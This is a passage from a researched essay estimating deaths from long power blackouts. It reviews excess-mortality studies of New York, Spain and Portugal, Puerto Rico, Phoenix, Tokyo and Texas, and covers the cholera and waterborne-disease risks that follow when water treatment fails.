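|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to about two weeks | Medicare patients who rely on powered equipment or certain care services, including dialysis | 4.5 million | 1.3% |
| Weeks, as insulin runs out | People with type 1 diabetes | 2 million | 0.6% |
| Months | People with type 2 diabetes | 22 million | 6.5% |

The order of the rows is more certain than the numbers. Many people in the first row would survive, including most of those counted because they use an electric bed or wheelchair. But the row leaves out privately insured patients. If there were 4.5 million of them, including them would bring the first two rows together to a little over 3% of the population. The last row should also include people who depend on other daily medicines, such as transplant recipients.

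Even if everyone in the first two rows died, the toll would be about 2–3% of the population, or around 7 to 11 million people. If a collapse killed a tenth or a half of the country, most of the dead would have to be people who were healthy when it began.

The share would be even smaller in poor countries, where few people get these treatments. Ethiopia has 5.8 haemodialysis patients per million people, about a fiftieth of the median rate, because most Ethiopians whose kidneys fail already die without dialysis.

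## Deaths counted after large blackouts

Researchers have estimated excess deaths from all causes after blackouts that lasted one day in New York, ten hours in Spain and Portugal, and months in Puerto Rico. Unlike counts of patients who depend on treatment, these estimates include people who were not patients. The patient counts show who is at risk in a blackout, but not how many of them die when hospitals ration care and neighbours lend generators.

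### Estimating excess deaths

Rich countries register nearly every death, so the observed number of deaths is usually reliable. The number expected without the blackout is estimated with a baseline model. Researchers fit the model to several years of past deaths, accounting for season, weather, day of the week and slow changes in the population. They then use it to predict deaths for the days being studied.

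Deaths also vary by chance. Spain normally has about 1,160 deaths a day in late April, and chance can easily move that number by 50 in either direction, so a blackout that killed 30 people there could go unnoticed in the national total. Researchers therefore give a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes zero, there may have been no extra deaths, but there may also have been as many as the top of the interval.

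Official death counts include only deaths that someone has individually attributed to the blackout. The link is fairly easy to establish when a family dies of carbon monoxide poisoning after running a generator indoors, but much harder when an 80-year-old dies of a heart attack after climbing ten flights of stairs. Official counts therefore consist largely of accidental deaths and miss most deaths from illness.

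### New York, August 2003

The blackout reached New York at about 4.10 pm on 14 August 2003. Power returned to some neighbourhoods by early on 15 August and to the whole city by that evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out*, modelled New York's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many more people than usual died on the two blackout days. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and all other deaths by 25%, or about 90 excess deaths in total. The estimate for accidental deaths is very uncertain (28% to 287%) because few New Yorkers die in accidents on an ordinary day. The estimate for other deaths is more precise (12% to 41%), and these deaths made up most of the excess.

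Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage* reported that the city's health department had attributed only six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide. Of the 90 excess deaths, 38 were from heart and circulatory disease, 3 were from respiratory disease, 37 were from other illnesses and 12 were accidents. The low number of respiratory deaths is surprising, since people who need help to breathe can survive the shortest time without power. Perhaps batteries, oxygen cylinders and hospitals were able to keep most of them alive for a day.

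Anderson suggested several ways the blackout could have killed people who were already ill. Ambulances were slow, most pharmacies and food shops were closed, and home medical equipment stopped working. Many people in tall buildings had no running water, and those without a lift had to use the stairs. None of these explanations was checked against individual deaths, so they are reasonable guesses.

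The day was also hot, with temperatures above 90°F (32°C). Anderson and Bell allowed for the weather in their model. *Health Impact in New York City During the Northeastern Blackout of 2003* (Lin, Fletcher and colleagues, 2011) found stronger effects during the blackout than on equally hot days, so heat alone does not explain the deaths.

Some people who die in a crisis would have died within days anyway. When there are many such people, deaths drop below normal soon afterwards. In New York, deaths stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, so the blackout seems to have done more than hasten deaths that were about to happen.

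### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12.33 pm on 28 April 2025 for about ten hours. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Fumes or fires from improvised sources of light, heat or power caused four of the eight deaths.

In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (2025), García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues used Spain's daily mortality monitoring system, which receives reports from 4,128 civil registries, to look for further deaths. The blackout disconnected the system for a few days, but the late reports arrived in time for the analysis. Spain had 20 fewer deaths than expected on the day of the blackout. It then had 84 more than expected on 29 April and 83 more on 30 April, an increase of 7.2% on each of those two days.

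There were an estimated 147 excess deaths over the three days, with an interval from −35 to 330. García-García and colleagues compared this with the three-day periods starting on 162 spring days across six years, and 11 of those periods had a larger excess. An increase of this size is therefore unusual but not rare, and the researchers declined to say that the blackout had caused it.

A year later, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, studied both countries, divided into 22 regions. They built three models from deaths since 2010 and used the one that best predicted deaths in each week of 2025 before the blackout. For Spain, they estimated 167 excess deaths over the three days, with an interval from 28 to 300. They report this as a 2.4% increase, which seems to be a mistake, because 167 is nearly 5% of the roughly 3,480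 deaths that García-García and colleagues expected.

The two estimates are close, so the disagreement is mainly about how much confidence to place in them. Konstantinoudis and Riou criticize the earlier report for not testing its model and for ignoring similarities between neighbouring regions. But of the six totals they estimated, covering three periods in each of two countries, only Spain's three-day total is clearly above zero. The studies also disagree about who died. García-García and colleagues found the largest excess among people aged 65 to 84, while Konstantinoudis and Riou found it among women aged 85 and over. Since both used Spanish death registrations, the age pattern may reflect the models as much as the blackout.

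In Portugal, Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated 6 excess deaths, with an interval from −65 to 73. Portugal's rate may have been no lower than Spain's. Mainland Portugal has about 10 million people, so at Spain's rate it would have had about 37 excess deaths, which is well inside that interval. If the rate was lower, Portugal's more centralised care for old people may have helped, as Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest.

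Over the full week, Spain's estimated excess deaths fall to 72, and the true number could easily be zero. Some very frail people may have died a few days early, or a short rise may be hard to detect in a total that includes several ordinary days. The blackout probably killed more people in Spain than the seven on the official list, but the evidence is much weaker than for New York.

### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

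Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and caused the longest blackout in US history, according to *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*. Satellites recorded an 80% drop in the island's night-time light. Outages lasted more than 120 days in 41% of rural municipalities and 29% of urban ones.

For months the official death toll from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico was 64. *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths* explains that this included only deaths whose documents named the hurricane as a cause. The island's forensic institute had to confirm each one, which meant bringing the body to San Juan or sending an examiner to it. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* adds that most doctors had no formal training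 in filling out death certificates. Some were reluctant to blame the hurricane because the judgement seemed subjective and they feared legal liability.

The Puerto Rican government stopped releasing death data in December 2017, so Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018) went door to door for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*. They surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households with 9,522 members, who reported 38 deaths between the hurricane and the end of the year. That death rate was 62% higher than in the same months of 2016 and implies 4,645 excess deaths across the island, with a confidence interval from 793 to 8,498.

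The interval is so wide because the sample contained few deaths. At the 2016 rate, about 23 people in the sample would have died anyway, so the estimate rests on about 15 extra deaths, each representing roughly 300 across the island. The survey also missed people who lived alone and died, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 5,740. But the estimate could also be too high, because the people in the sample were older than the average Puerto Rican and so would have had a higher death rate even in a normal year.

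Another reason for caution is that the households reported only 18 deaths for the nearly nine months before the hurricane. A normal rate of about 8 per 1,000 a year would have produced more than 50. Kishore and colleagues thought people were unlikely to misreport a death in their own household, but the survey seems to have missed or misdated many of the earlier deaths.

The government released its death registrations three days after the survey was published, according to *Post-Hurricane Vital Statistics Expose Fragility of Puerto Rico's Health System* (2018). A George Washington University team commissioned by the governor used these registrations instead of a sample. They counted 16,608 deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, an excess of 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) over the 13,633 they expected.

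The estimate of 2,975 covers a different period from the survey's 4,645, though people often compare the two. Up to the end of December, death registrations give 2,098 excess deaths, which is less than half the survey's estimate but well within its confidence interval. The registrations are better evidence because they include almost every death on the island.

The registration study's weakness is that its baseline depends on how many people were still in Puerto Rico. Many left after the hurricane, and a smaller population should have fewer deaths. The journal version of the study, *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018), reports only 1,191 excess deaths (836 to 1,544) under the assumption that no more people left than usual. This interval does not overlap with the one for the study's main estimate, because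 confidence intervals account for chance but not for a wrong assumption about the population.

Some adjustment for departures is clearly right, but this one may be too large. It lowers the expected deaths by about 12%, although the population fell by only about 8%, and Kishore and colleagues found that half of those who left for good were 25 or younger. But *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* cites a review of the estimates that puts the toll at 3,000 to 3,500 after accounting for departures. A toll of around 3,000 by the end of winter is therefore reasonable, and the actual toll is almost certainly above 1,000.

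### Deaths from delayed care

Relatives told Kishore's team that about a third of the 38 deaths followed delayed or interrupted medical care. They blamed the hurricane directly for nearly one in ten. A third is about 13 deaths, close to the roughly 15 extra deaths in the sample, so lost care could account for most of the excess. But relatives can't always know whether a doctor would have saved someone, and the researchers had no way to check.

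Problems with medical care were common. Of all households surveyed, 14% had trouble getting medicines, nearly 10% had trouble using breathing equipment that needs electricity, and 9% found a medical facility closed.

*A Closer Look at Indirect Causes of Death After Hurricane Maria* (Lugo and Rivera, 2023) uses death certificates to estimate excess deaths from each cause up to March 2018. Heart disease was the largest named cause, with 587 excess deaths (284 to 916). Diabetes accounted for 252, more than a third of them in the first 11 days, which fits how quickly people fall ill without insulin. Sepsis (a severe reaction to infection) accounted for 153 and kidney failure for 129. Lugo and Rivera found no clear increase in deaths from cancer, suicide or traffic accidents.

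Lugo and Rivera suggest that kidney patients died because dialysis centres lost power and their generators were not designed for long use. They link the sepsis deaths to a shortage of drinking water and poor access to intensive care. Death certificates can't confirm either explanation, but the pattern of deaths fits a failure of services much better than injuries from wind and flooding. Poverty also mattered. Deaths were 43% above the expected number in the least developed municipalities, compared with 22% for the island as a whole.

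### Deaths per day without power

The three blackouts differed greatly in size and length, so the table gives each toll as deaths per million people per day without power. The ranges are approximate and reflect only the published intervals for deaths, not uncertainty about how long people were without power.

| Blackout | Excess deaths | People affected | Time without power | Deaths per million per day without power |
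|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | 90 | 8 million | 1.2 days | 9 (5 to 15) |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025, first three days | 173 | 55 million | 0.4 days | 8 (1 to 14) |
| Puerto Rico to the end of 2017, registrations | 2,098 | 3.3 million | 84 days | 8 (7 to 8) |
| Puerto Rico to the end of 2017, survey | 4,645 | 3.3 million | 84 days | 17 (3 to 31) |

The New York population comes from *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*, and the 84 days is the average that households reported to Kishore's team. Adjusting for neighbourhoods that got power back early would raise New York's rate somewhat. Using the whole week for Spain and Portugal would cut their rate to about 2, with zero well within the range.

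Apart from the survey, the estimates are all close to 8 or 9 extra deaths per million people for each day without power. These places normally have somewhat more than 20 deaths per million people a day, so a day without power seems to raise deaths by about a third. The estimates probably agree this closely partly by luck, since two of the ranges are wide.

Total deaths rise with the length of a blackout, but there is no sign that each further day is more dangerous than the last. In Puerto Rico the daily risk fell. Lugo and Rivera's estimates for all causes add up to about 43 excess deaths a day in late September, 20 in October and 9 in November. Most homes had no electricity for most of that time, so the return of power can explain only part of the fall. The frailest people may also have died first, and supplies and repair crews were arriving. Remote households went without power for longer,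 but Kishore and colleagues found no clear link between remoteness and the death rate. They counted only 38 deaths, which is too few to rule one out.

Puerto Rico's figures also include deaths from the storm itself and from blocked roads, so the power cut alone probably killed fewer people than the table implies. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* helps separate the effects of outage and storm by comparing 299 Florida nursing homes that lost power during Hurricane Irma with 292 that kept it. Deaths in the homes that lost power were about 25% higher within a week and about 12% higher within 30 days. Losing power therefore seems to increase deaths even when the storm is the same, with most of the effect coming early. The researchers did not know how long most of these outages lasted. Heat or cold can add many more deaths, as in the Texas freeze of 2021, but the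 weather was mild during the blackout in Spain and Portugal.

At Puerto Rico's average rate, a year-long blackout would kill about 0.3% of a population, or roughly a million people in the United States. That is far below the 2–3% of Americans who might be at risk within weeks without powered equipment, care or insulin, because most patients in Puerto Rico still got some treatment. Food, fuel and medicine kept arriving from the mainland, and people could leave for places with working services. Without that help, daily deaths could rise instead of fall as stocks of clean water and food ran out. Those stocks did not run out on a large scale in any of these three blackouts.

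## Heat and cold without power

None of these three blackouts happened during a freeze or an extreme heatwave, so a power cut in dangerous weather may have a higher death rate. Air conditioners and most heating systems stop when the power fails, leaving people at whatever temperature their building reaches.

### How heat and cold kill

The body gets rid of heat by sending more blood to the skin and by sweating. Both strain the heart, and sweating also uses up water and salt. Once the air is hotter than the skin, at about 35°C, the body can cool itself only by sweating. In heatstroke, the core temperature rises above about 40°C and organs begin to fail. Many people who die in a heatwave have a heart attack or kidney failure before their core gets that hot. In the cold, blood vessels near the skin narrow, which raises blood pressure and makes heart attacks and strokes more likely. Hypothermia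 begins when the core temperature falls below 35°C.

Old people are most at risk because their bodies regulate temperature less well. More than 70% of older adults also have cardiovascular disease, according to *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*. The review *Heat Tolerance in Older Adults* finds that heat is more dangerous from about age 75 and, in many studies, for women.

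How hot or cold people get without power also depends on the building. A house with thick walls, shutters and windows on opposite sides can stay tolerable in summer without electricity, and people can heat a house that has a wood stove. Many newer buildings rely on powered heating and cooling instead. A glass tower whose windows barely open traps heat, and an all-electric flat has no chimney for a stove. Newsday (2026) reported during a winter storm that homes in the southern United States typically aren't built for northern winters, and that many people there live in poorly insulated mobile homes.

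### A simulated blackout in three cities

Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023), in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, estimated how many people would die if Atlanta, Detroit or Phoenix lost power during a five-day heatwave. For each city they chose a real heatwave from between 1994 and 2006 that was severe but not the worst on record.

The researchers first modelled the outdoor temperature for each square kilometre, then used a building model to estimate the temperature inside single-storey houses, two-storey houses and blocks of flats of the kinds found in each city. They filled these homes with a synthetic population that matched census data on age, sex and income, and calculated the temperature each person would experience hour by hour. In the simulated blackout, no home has power for 48 hours, and electricity then returns in stages over the next 72.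 They assumed that everyone stays at home and opens the windows whenever that would cool the rooms.

The last step was to estimate deaths from these temperatures. Existing studies relate deaths to outdoor temperature at a weather station, not to indoor temperature. Stone and colleagues therefore converted the temperature each person was exposed to in the blackout into the outdoor temperature that would normally correspond to it, then used the existing studies to find the risk of death at that outdoor temperature.

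| City | Homes with central air conditioning | Average rise in temperature experienced | Heat deaths, power on | Heat deaths, blackout | Emergency visits, power on | Emergency visits, blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 94% | 2.2°C | 2 | 6 | 76 | 12,540 |
| Detroit | 53% | 1.6°C | 107 | 221 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Phoenix | 99% | 6.4°C | 19 | 13,250 | 260 | 816,570 |

The Phoenix deaths amount to 0.9% of the city's population, and the emergency visits equal more than half of it. Phoenix is much hotter than the other two cities, with simulated days that reach 45°C and nights that fall only to about 32°C, so opening a window brings little relief. Its residents also lose more protection in a blackout, because nearly all of them have air conditioning. Many people in Detroit lack it, so heat kills far more people there than in Phoenix when the power is on, and the blackout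 only about doubles the toll. The paper describes the increase in Phoenix as about 700%, but its figures give about 700-fold.

### Doubts about the Phoenix figure

About 160 people would normally die in Phoenix in five days from all causes, so the simulated blackout kills more than 80 times the usual number. In the study that supplied the risk of death, Phoenix had only 21% more deaths at 40.6°C than at 33.3°C, so the model has to extend that relationship far beyond the weather anyone has observed. If the risk kept rising at the same rate per degree, an 80-fold increase would require an outdoor temperature of more than 110°C. The model may use a steeper curve at the highest temperatures, and some of its residents face much higher risks than others, so it need not have assigned such a temperature to everyone.

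The conversion from indoor to outdoor temperature probably explains the high death estimate. An air-conditioned room stays near 24°C whether it is 35°C or 45°C outside, so a large change outdoors normally goes with a tiny change indoors. Using that relationship to convert a six-degree rise indoors into an outdoor equivalent therefore gives a very large rise. Phoenix residents experience an average of 32.7°C in the simulated blackout, close to Delhi's average in June. Delhi does not lose nearly 1% of its people in five days at that temperature, although its residents are more used to heat and the Phoenix average includes hotter hours before the power returns.

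The result is also very sensitive to small errors. In another run, reflective roofs lowered the average temperature by only 1.3°C and cut deaths in Phoenix by 66%. An error of one degree in the building model could therefore more than double or more than halve the estimated number of deaths.

Stone and colleagues compare their estimate with deaths among homeless people in the Phoenix area, where heat killed 130 out of about 8,200 in 2021, or 1.6%. They acknowledge that those deaths occurred over a whole warm season. If a quarter of them had come in the worst five days, the rate for those days would have been 0.4%, less than half the simulated rate. Even if their estimate of 13,250 deaths is too high, a rate of 0.4% would still mean more than 5,000 deaths in Phoenix.

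The assumption that everyone stays at home also raises the estimate. In a regional blackout, many people could drive somewhere cooler. Even in a worldwide one, a full tank would get people from Phoenix to the mountain town of Flagstaff, which is about 230 km away and would be more than 10°C cooler, though a small town could not house a million people.

Cooling centres would make less difference. Stone and colleagues estimate that each city's centres could hold less than 1–2% of its population. Not everyone who needs a shelter goes to one, either. PBS reported that during a winter storm in January 2026, nearly 440 people spent a night in Nashville's community centres while more than 110,000 outages remained in and around the city.

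Other assumptions make the estimate too low for a lasting collapse. In the simulation, power starts to return after two days, which would not happen if someone kept undoing the repairs. The risks of death come from years when hospitals and taps were working, but Phoenix has fewer than 3,000 emergency beds for its 816,570 simulated visits. The simulation also doesn't account for the loss of tap water, even though people who are sweating heavily need far more water than usual.

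### The Tokyo area, September 2019

A typhoon on 9 September 2019 left about 93,200 households around Tokyo without power in warm weather. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* (Yamasaki, Kamada and colleagues, 2024) used the outage as a natural experiment, comparing 46 districts that lost power with 90 that did not. The study leaves out Tokyo itself because it had no figures for heat illness there.

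Ambulances carried about twice as many people with heat illness as they would have without the outage, and the increase lasted six days. Deaths from all causes were 11% higher (2% to 22%) in the first three days, with no clear increase afterwards.

Yamasaki and colleagues doubt that the outage caused all of those deaths. The affected districts already had more deaths than the others before the typhoon, so an existing upward trend may explain part of the rise. They also checked whether hot days did more harm where electricity use fell further, and found this pattern for heat illness but not for deaths. If the extra deaths were real, some may have come from failed equipment rather than heat. In Chiba, the worst-hit prefecture, officials registered nine deaths linked to the disaster, one of them after a home oxygen device lost power.

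The study probably understates the danger to a household without power, because many homes in the affected districts still had electricity. The study is also weak evidence about Phoenix, because the affected districts averaged about 28°C on the day of the typhoon, compared with more than 37°C in the simulated Phoenix heatwave.

### Texas, February 2021

The best-documented case of a large blackout in severe cold is the Texas freeze of February 2021. A University of Houston survey reported in The Texas Tribune (2021) found that almost 70% of people on the state's main grid lost power, for an average of 42 hours, and almost half lost running water.

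The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Cold exposure killed 161, most of them aged 60 or over, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Another 25 died when an existing illness got worse, for example because they could not get dialysis or oxygen. Road accidents killed 22, carbon monoxide 19, fires 10, and falls and other injuries 9.

Burning fuel gives off carbon monoxide, a colourless, odourless gas that builds up when people run generators, barbecues or cars indoors to keep warm. *Mortality Surveillance During Winter Storm Uri, United States* (Hanchey, Jiva and colleagues, 2023) notes that more than 1,400 people in Texas needed treatment for it. Toronto's emergency departments had 98 cases during an ice storm in 2013, while Ottawa, which had no major outages, had one, according to *Assessing health impacts of the December 2013 Ice storm in Ontario, Canada*. Portable generators cause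 up to 76% of carbon monoxide deaths in disasters, and a 5.5-kilowatt model gives off as much of the gas as six cars, according to *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning and Flooding*. In a long collapse these generators would run out of fuel, but burning charcoal or wood also gives off the gas.

The true death toll in Texas was almost certainly much higher than 246. BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths (426 to 978) in the week ending 20 February, not counting COVID-19. Ariel Karlinsky, an economist it had consulted, later put the figure at 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). The state health department replied that this was a statistical exercise, while its own figure was a count.

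Official counts miss many deaths from cold because hypothermia is hard to confirm unless someone measured the patient's temperature before death. Deaths from heart disease rose by more than 200 in the worst week. In Galveston County, a medical examiner changed an 89-year-old woman's cause of death from heart failure to exposure after a reporter described the circumstances. The woman's oxygen supply had been off for about 18 hours.

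Karlinsky thinks the Texas outage caused most of the excess deaths, because neighbouring states had bad weather but kept their power and saw no similar rise. The comparison is imperfect because their weather and housing were not identical to Texas's, but the difference in deaths is hard to explain without the blackout.

Averaged over everyone in Texas, 42 hours without power for 70% of people is about 1.2 days each. The BuzzFeed estimate therefore works out at about 20 deaths per million people for each day without power (12 to 28), more than twice the rate in New York, Spain and Portugal, or Puerto Rico. A shortage of outside help may also explain part of the difference. Texan cities usually send ambulances to one another after a disaster, but this storm hit the whole state at once and "there was no one coming," according to Darrell Pile, who helps coordinate emergency care around Houston.

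Some deaths came weeks after the storm. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) compared 231 Texas nursing homes that lost power or water with 943 that lost neither. From the second to the fifth week after the storm, outages raised the share of residents who died each week by 0.13 percentage points (0.03 to 0.23). That comes to roughly 40 extra deaths among 8,500 residents. Homes that lost both power and water had a larger increase of 0.60 points (0.04 to 1.16), while those that lost only one showed no clear increase. COVID-19 vaccines were reducing deaths in nursing homes at the time, so slower vaccination in the homes with outages could explain some of the difference.

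The January 2026 storm left nearly a million customers across the South without power on one evening (Michigan Public, 2026). At least 85 people had died by 29 January (Good Morning America, *At least 85 deaths reported as bitter cold grips South*, 2026). This figure includes accidents with cars, sleds and snowplows, which had little to do with lost power. But it may also miss deaths, because it counts only those attributed to the storm. In Texas, the official count was only about a third of the excess-death estimate.

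### Season and climate in a worldwide collapse

A worldwide collapse in January would stop heating across North America, Europe and northern Asia in midwinter. One in July would stop cooling in the Gulf states, the southern United States and much of China, but would give people in colder countries a few months to gather fuel. Many people in poor countries have never had air conditioning or electric heating, so they would notice little change in temperature, and any deaths from heat among them would not be due to the blackout.

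Heat kills quickly. The risk is highest on the day of exposure, according to *Heat Tolerance in Older Adults*, and the rise in deaths around Tokyo lasted three days. Cold can take longer, as evidence from the Texas nursing homes suggests. The toll then levels off because the weather changes, many of the frailest people have already died, and the survivors adapt. Their bodies partly adjust to heat over a summer, and households learn to live in one room, share a stove or move in with neighbours. Deaths would rise again with each extreme season, but fewer very frail people would be left.

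If the Texas rate of 20 deaths per million per day continued through a 90-day winter, about 0.2% of the population would die. The share could be several times higher in places such as Siberia and central Canada, where the average winter day is colder than that week in Texas, and nobody would be restoring the power. But most winter days in London or New York are milder than that week. Few Texans had time to prepare, whereas people facing a whole winter can find other ways to keep warm, as many Ukrainians have had to do under attack. Burning wood adds a risk, because smoke and cold are dangerous together. *Association between compound PM2.5-cold events and population-specific mortality* found 56% more deaths from non-accidental causes when cold spells coincided with heavy air pollution in Zigong, China.

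Even at ten times the Texas rate, cold would kill only about 2% of the population in a winter. Hunger could raise the toll in later winters, since a starving body produces less heat and has less fat to insulate it.

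## Epidemics after water treatment and sanitation fail

The blackouts in New York, Texas, Spain and Portugal were too short to cause large epidemics of waterborne disease, and Puerto Rico received food and water by air. In a longer collapse, many healthy people could die from drinking water with sewage in it.

### From stopped pumps to disease

Most waterworks filter river or lake water to remove dirt and most microbes, then add chlorine to kill the rest. When the pumps stop, pressure in the mains falls and dirty water can seep in from the soil through cracks. Any chlorine left in the pipes soon loses its effect. By then untreated sewage is also flowing into the rivers, and people who have to carry their water home tend to wash their hands less.

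Much of the diarrhoea that follows the loss of clean water and sanitation comes from microbes that circulate everywhere, such as rotavirus, and it is most dangerous to small children. Typhoid, a bacterial infection, causes weeks of fever and kills perhaps 10–20% of patients who get no antibiotics. Cholera kills fastest, but an epidemic can't begin until someone brings the bacterium in. If travel stopped in a worldwide collapse, some countries might escape cholera for a long time.

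The cholera toxin makes the gut secrete salt, and water follows it. The worst-affected patients lose more than a litre an hour and can die within six to eight hours, according to the clinical summary *Cholera*. Plain water does not save them, because the gut cannot absorb enough of it. But the gut can still absorb salt and sugar together, which draws in water too, according to *Oral and Enteral Resuscitation of Burn Shock*. The infection clears within a few days, so patients who replace their fluids until then nearly always survive.

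This treatment greatly lowers the case fatality rate, the share of people with a disease who die of it. About half of severe cholera patients die without treatment and under 1% die with it, according to another review titled *Cholera*, written with reference to Syria's outbreak. Families can make the drink from a litre of clean water, six teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt. Severely dehydrated patients need a drip. A 60-kilogram adult can need about 20 litres of sterile fluid in the first day, and a collapse would make that fluid very scarce.

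On 16 February 2025, a projectile reportedly hit the power plant near Kosti, a city in Sudan, and the blackout stopped the city's water pumps. People bought water from donkey carts, many of which filled up at the river. Cholera broke out on 20 February, and by 5 March the local treatment centre had admitted 2,718 patients, 92 of whom died, according to *Thousands of cholera patients treated in Sudan’s White Nile State* (2025) by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). MSF was supporting the centre, which helps explain why only about 3% of the patients died.

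### Hamburg and Altona, 1892

The best evidence that water treatment prevents such epidemics comes from a natural experiment in 1892 in Hamburg and Altona, separate cities that had grown into one built-up area. Both drank from the river Elbe. Hamburg took its water from upstream of the city and did not filter it. Altona took much dirtier water, from downstream of where both cities discharged their sewage, but filtered it slowly through sand.

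In *Bacteriological Diagnosis of Cholera, Water-Filtration and Cholera*, the bacteriologist Robert Koch described how closely the spread of cholera in Hamburg and Altona matched their water supplies. Along one street on the border, only people on the Hamburg side caught the disease. Nobody fell ill in the Hamburger Platz, a crowded group of workers' homes that belonged to Hamburg but had Altona's water.

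*History of Sanitation* reports that cholera killed 8,605 of Hamburg's 640,000 people (1.3%) and 328 of Altona's 143,000 (0.2%). This comparison understates the benefit of filtering, because Koch traced at least 400 of the roughly 500 cases he reported in Altona to Hamburg, the harbour or contact with people infected there.

Max von Pettenkofer, who believed that cholera depended on the soil, suggested that unfiltered water had merely made Hamburg's houses and streets dirtier. Koch replied that the water added very little dirt compared with ordinary life, and that Hamburg had some of the best sewers in the world. His argument is convincing, and it means that good sewers do not protect a city whose drinking water is contaminated.

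The epidemic lasted ten weeks and killed more than half of the people who fell ill, according to German History in Documents and Images. It caused about 190 deaths per million people a day, more than 20 times the rate in the New York or Puerto Rico blackouts.

Knutsson (2020), in *The Effect of Water Filtration on Cholera Mortality*, found a similar pattern within one city. When cholera reached Stockholm in 1866, some houses had filtered tap water and others relied on wells and lakes. The two groups had similar death rates before and after the epidemic, but during it the rate was up to twice as high in the houses without filtered water.

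### When a city loses its clean water

Newcastle is a better example than Hamburg of a city losing a protection it already had, because Hamburg had never filtered its water. Newcastle got good water from a stream in 1848, but by 1853 the supply was too small, and the water company went back to pumping from the polluted Tyne. Cholera killed 41 people per 10,000 in 1849 and 178 per 10,000 in 1853, almost as many as in 1831, before there were any waterworks. *Fermenting Alvine Excretions as a Source of Disease* adds that people who used local pumps had diarrhoea but no cholera, and that deaths declined once the river water was out of the pipes.

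Scattered cholera cases appeared across Altona in the winter after the great epidemic, and Koch attributes them to a frozen sand filter. He explains that a layer of mud on top of the sand does most of the filtering, and that the water must pass through slowly. In January 1893 the temperature dropped while workers were cleaning one of the filters, and the sand froze. Water then rushed through the few places that were still open. Koch found the bacterium in the river and in a settling tank but not in the filtered water, so his explanation is likely but not proven.

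At an asylum in Nietleben, the water filters were too small for the roughly 1,000 residents. Staff cleaned them so often that the mud layer never formed properly. A test found 302,400 germs per cubic centimetre before filtering and 52,410 after. A filter in good order leaves fewer than 100. Cholera bacteria got into the taps and caused an epidemic.

In Newcastle and Nietleben, the pumps kept running throughout. A partly working water system can be more dangerous than a dry one because it delivers the same contaminated water to everybody. Restoring a city's pumps during a collapse without restoring its filters or chlorine could therefore start an epidemic.

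### The dispute over American water filtration

Economists disagree about how many lives US cities saved when they began to filter and chlorinate their water in the early 20th century. In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), Cutler and Miller compared death rates in 13 large cities before and after each adopted these methods, using data from 1900 to 1936. They credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in total mortality and three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality.

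Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, found much smaller effects. They linked filtration to an 11–12% reduction in infant mortality, but chlorination, sewage treatment and clean-milk rules seem to have contributed nothing to the decline.

Part of the disagreement comes from copying errors. In a reply published the same year, Anderson and colleagues note that Cutler and Miller have acknowledged transcribing data wrongly when calculating infant death rates. Cutler and Miller's corrected estimates show a smaller effect on infants.

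The argument over total mortality is mostly about population figures. The census counted people only once a decade, so researchers have to estimate the population in the years between to calculate death rates. If they underestimate a growing city's population, its death rate will be too high. Anderson and colleagues found that using the Census Bureau's estimates halved the effect of filtration on total mortality, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Cutler and Miller defended their figures in a 2022 comment and put clean water's share of the decline at 38%, down from 43%.

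Both sides accept that filtration prevented typhoid. *Water Filtration in America* (1901) reports that Albany averaged 85 typhoid deaths a year before it began filtering its water in August 1899, and had 24 in the following 11 months. But Albany had about 94,000 people, so even in bad years typhoid killed only about 0.1% of them.

The higher estimate for total mortality also implies a modest number of deaths. The US death rate fell from about 17 per 1,000 people in 1900 to under 12 in 1936. If death rates in the cities fell by a similar amount, 38% of that decline is about 2 deaths per 1,000 people a year, or 0.2% of the population. Anderson and colleagues' results imply a much lower figure.

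A sudden loss of clean water could be considerably worse than either estimate. Knutsson points out that cholera had disappeared from North America by the time these cities filtered their water, so the studies could not measure protection against it. The cities also improved their water over decades, while a collapse would end water treatment, sewage pumping and hospital care within weeks. On the other hand, people now know that germs cause these diseases and that boiling water kills the germs. The two estimates are therefore useful for judging the everyday harm from dirty water, but Hamburg and Newcastle are better guides to an epidemic.

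### Cholera since 2008

The table uses official counts, rounded for Zimbabwe, Haiti and Yemen.

| Epidemic | Cases | Deaths | Case fatality rate | Deaths as share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, August 2008 to July 2009 | 98,600 | 4,300 | 4% | 0.03% |
| Haiti, October 2010 to early 2019 | 820,000 | 9,800 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Yemen, October 2016 to 2021 | 2.5 million (suspected) | 4,000 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
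| Sudan, July 2024 to January 2026 | 124,418 | 3,573 | 3% | 0.007% |
| Sudan, May to September 2026 | nearly 3,000 | 250 | 8% | 0.0005% |

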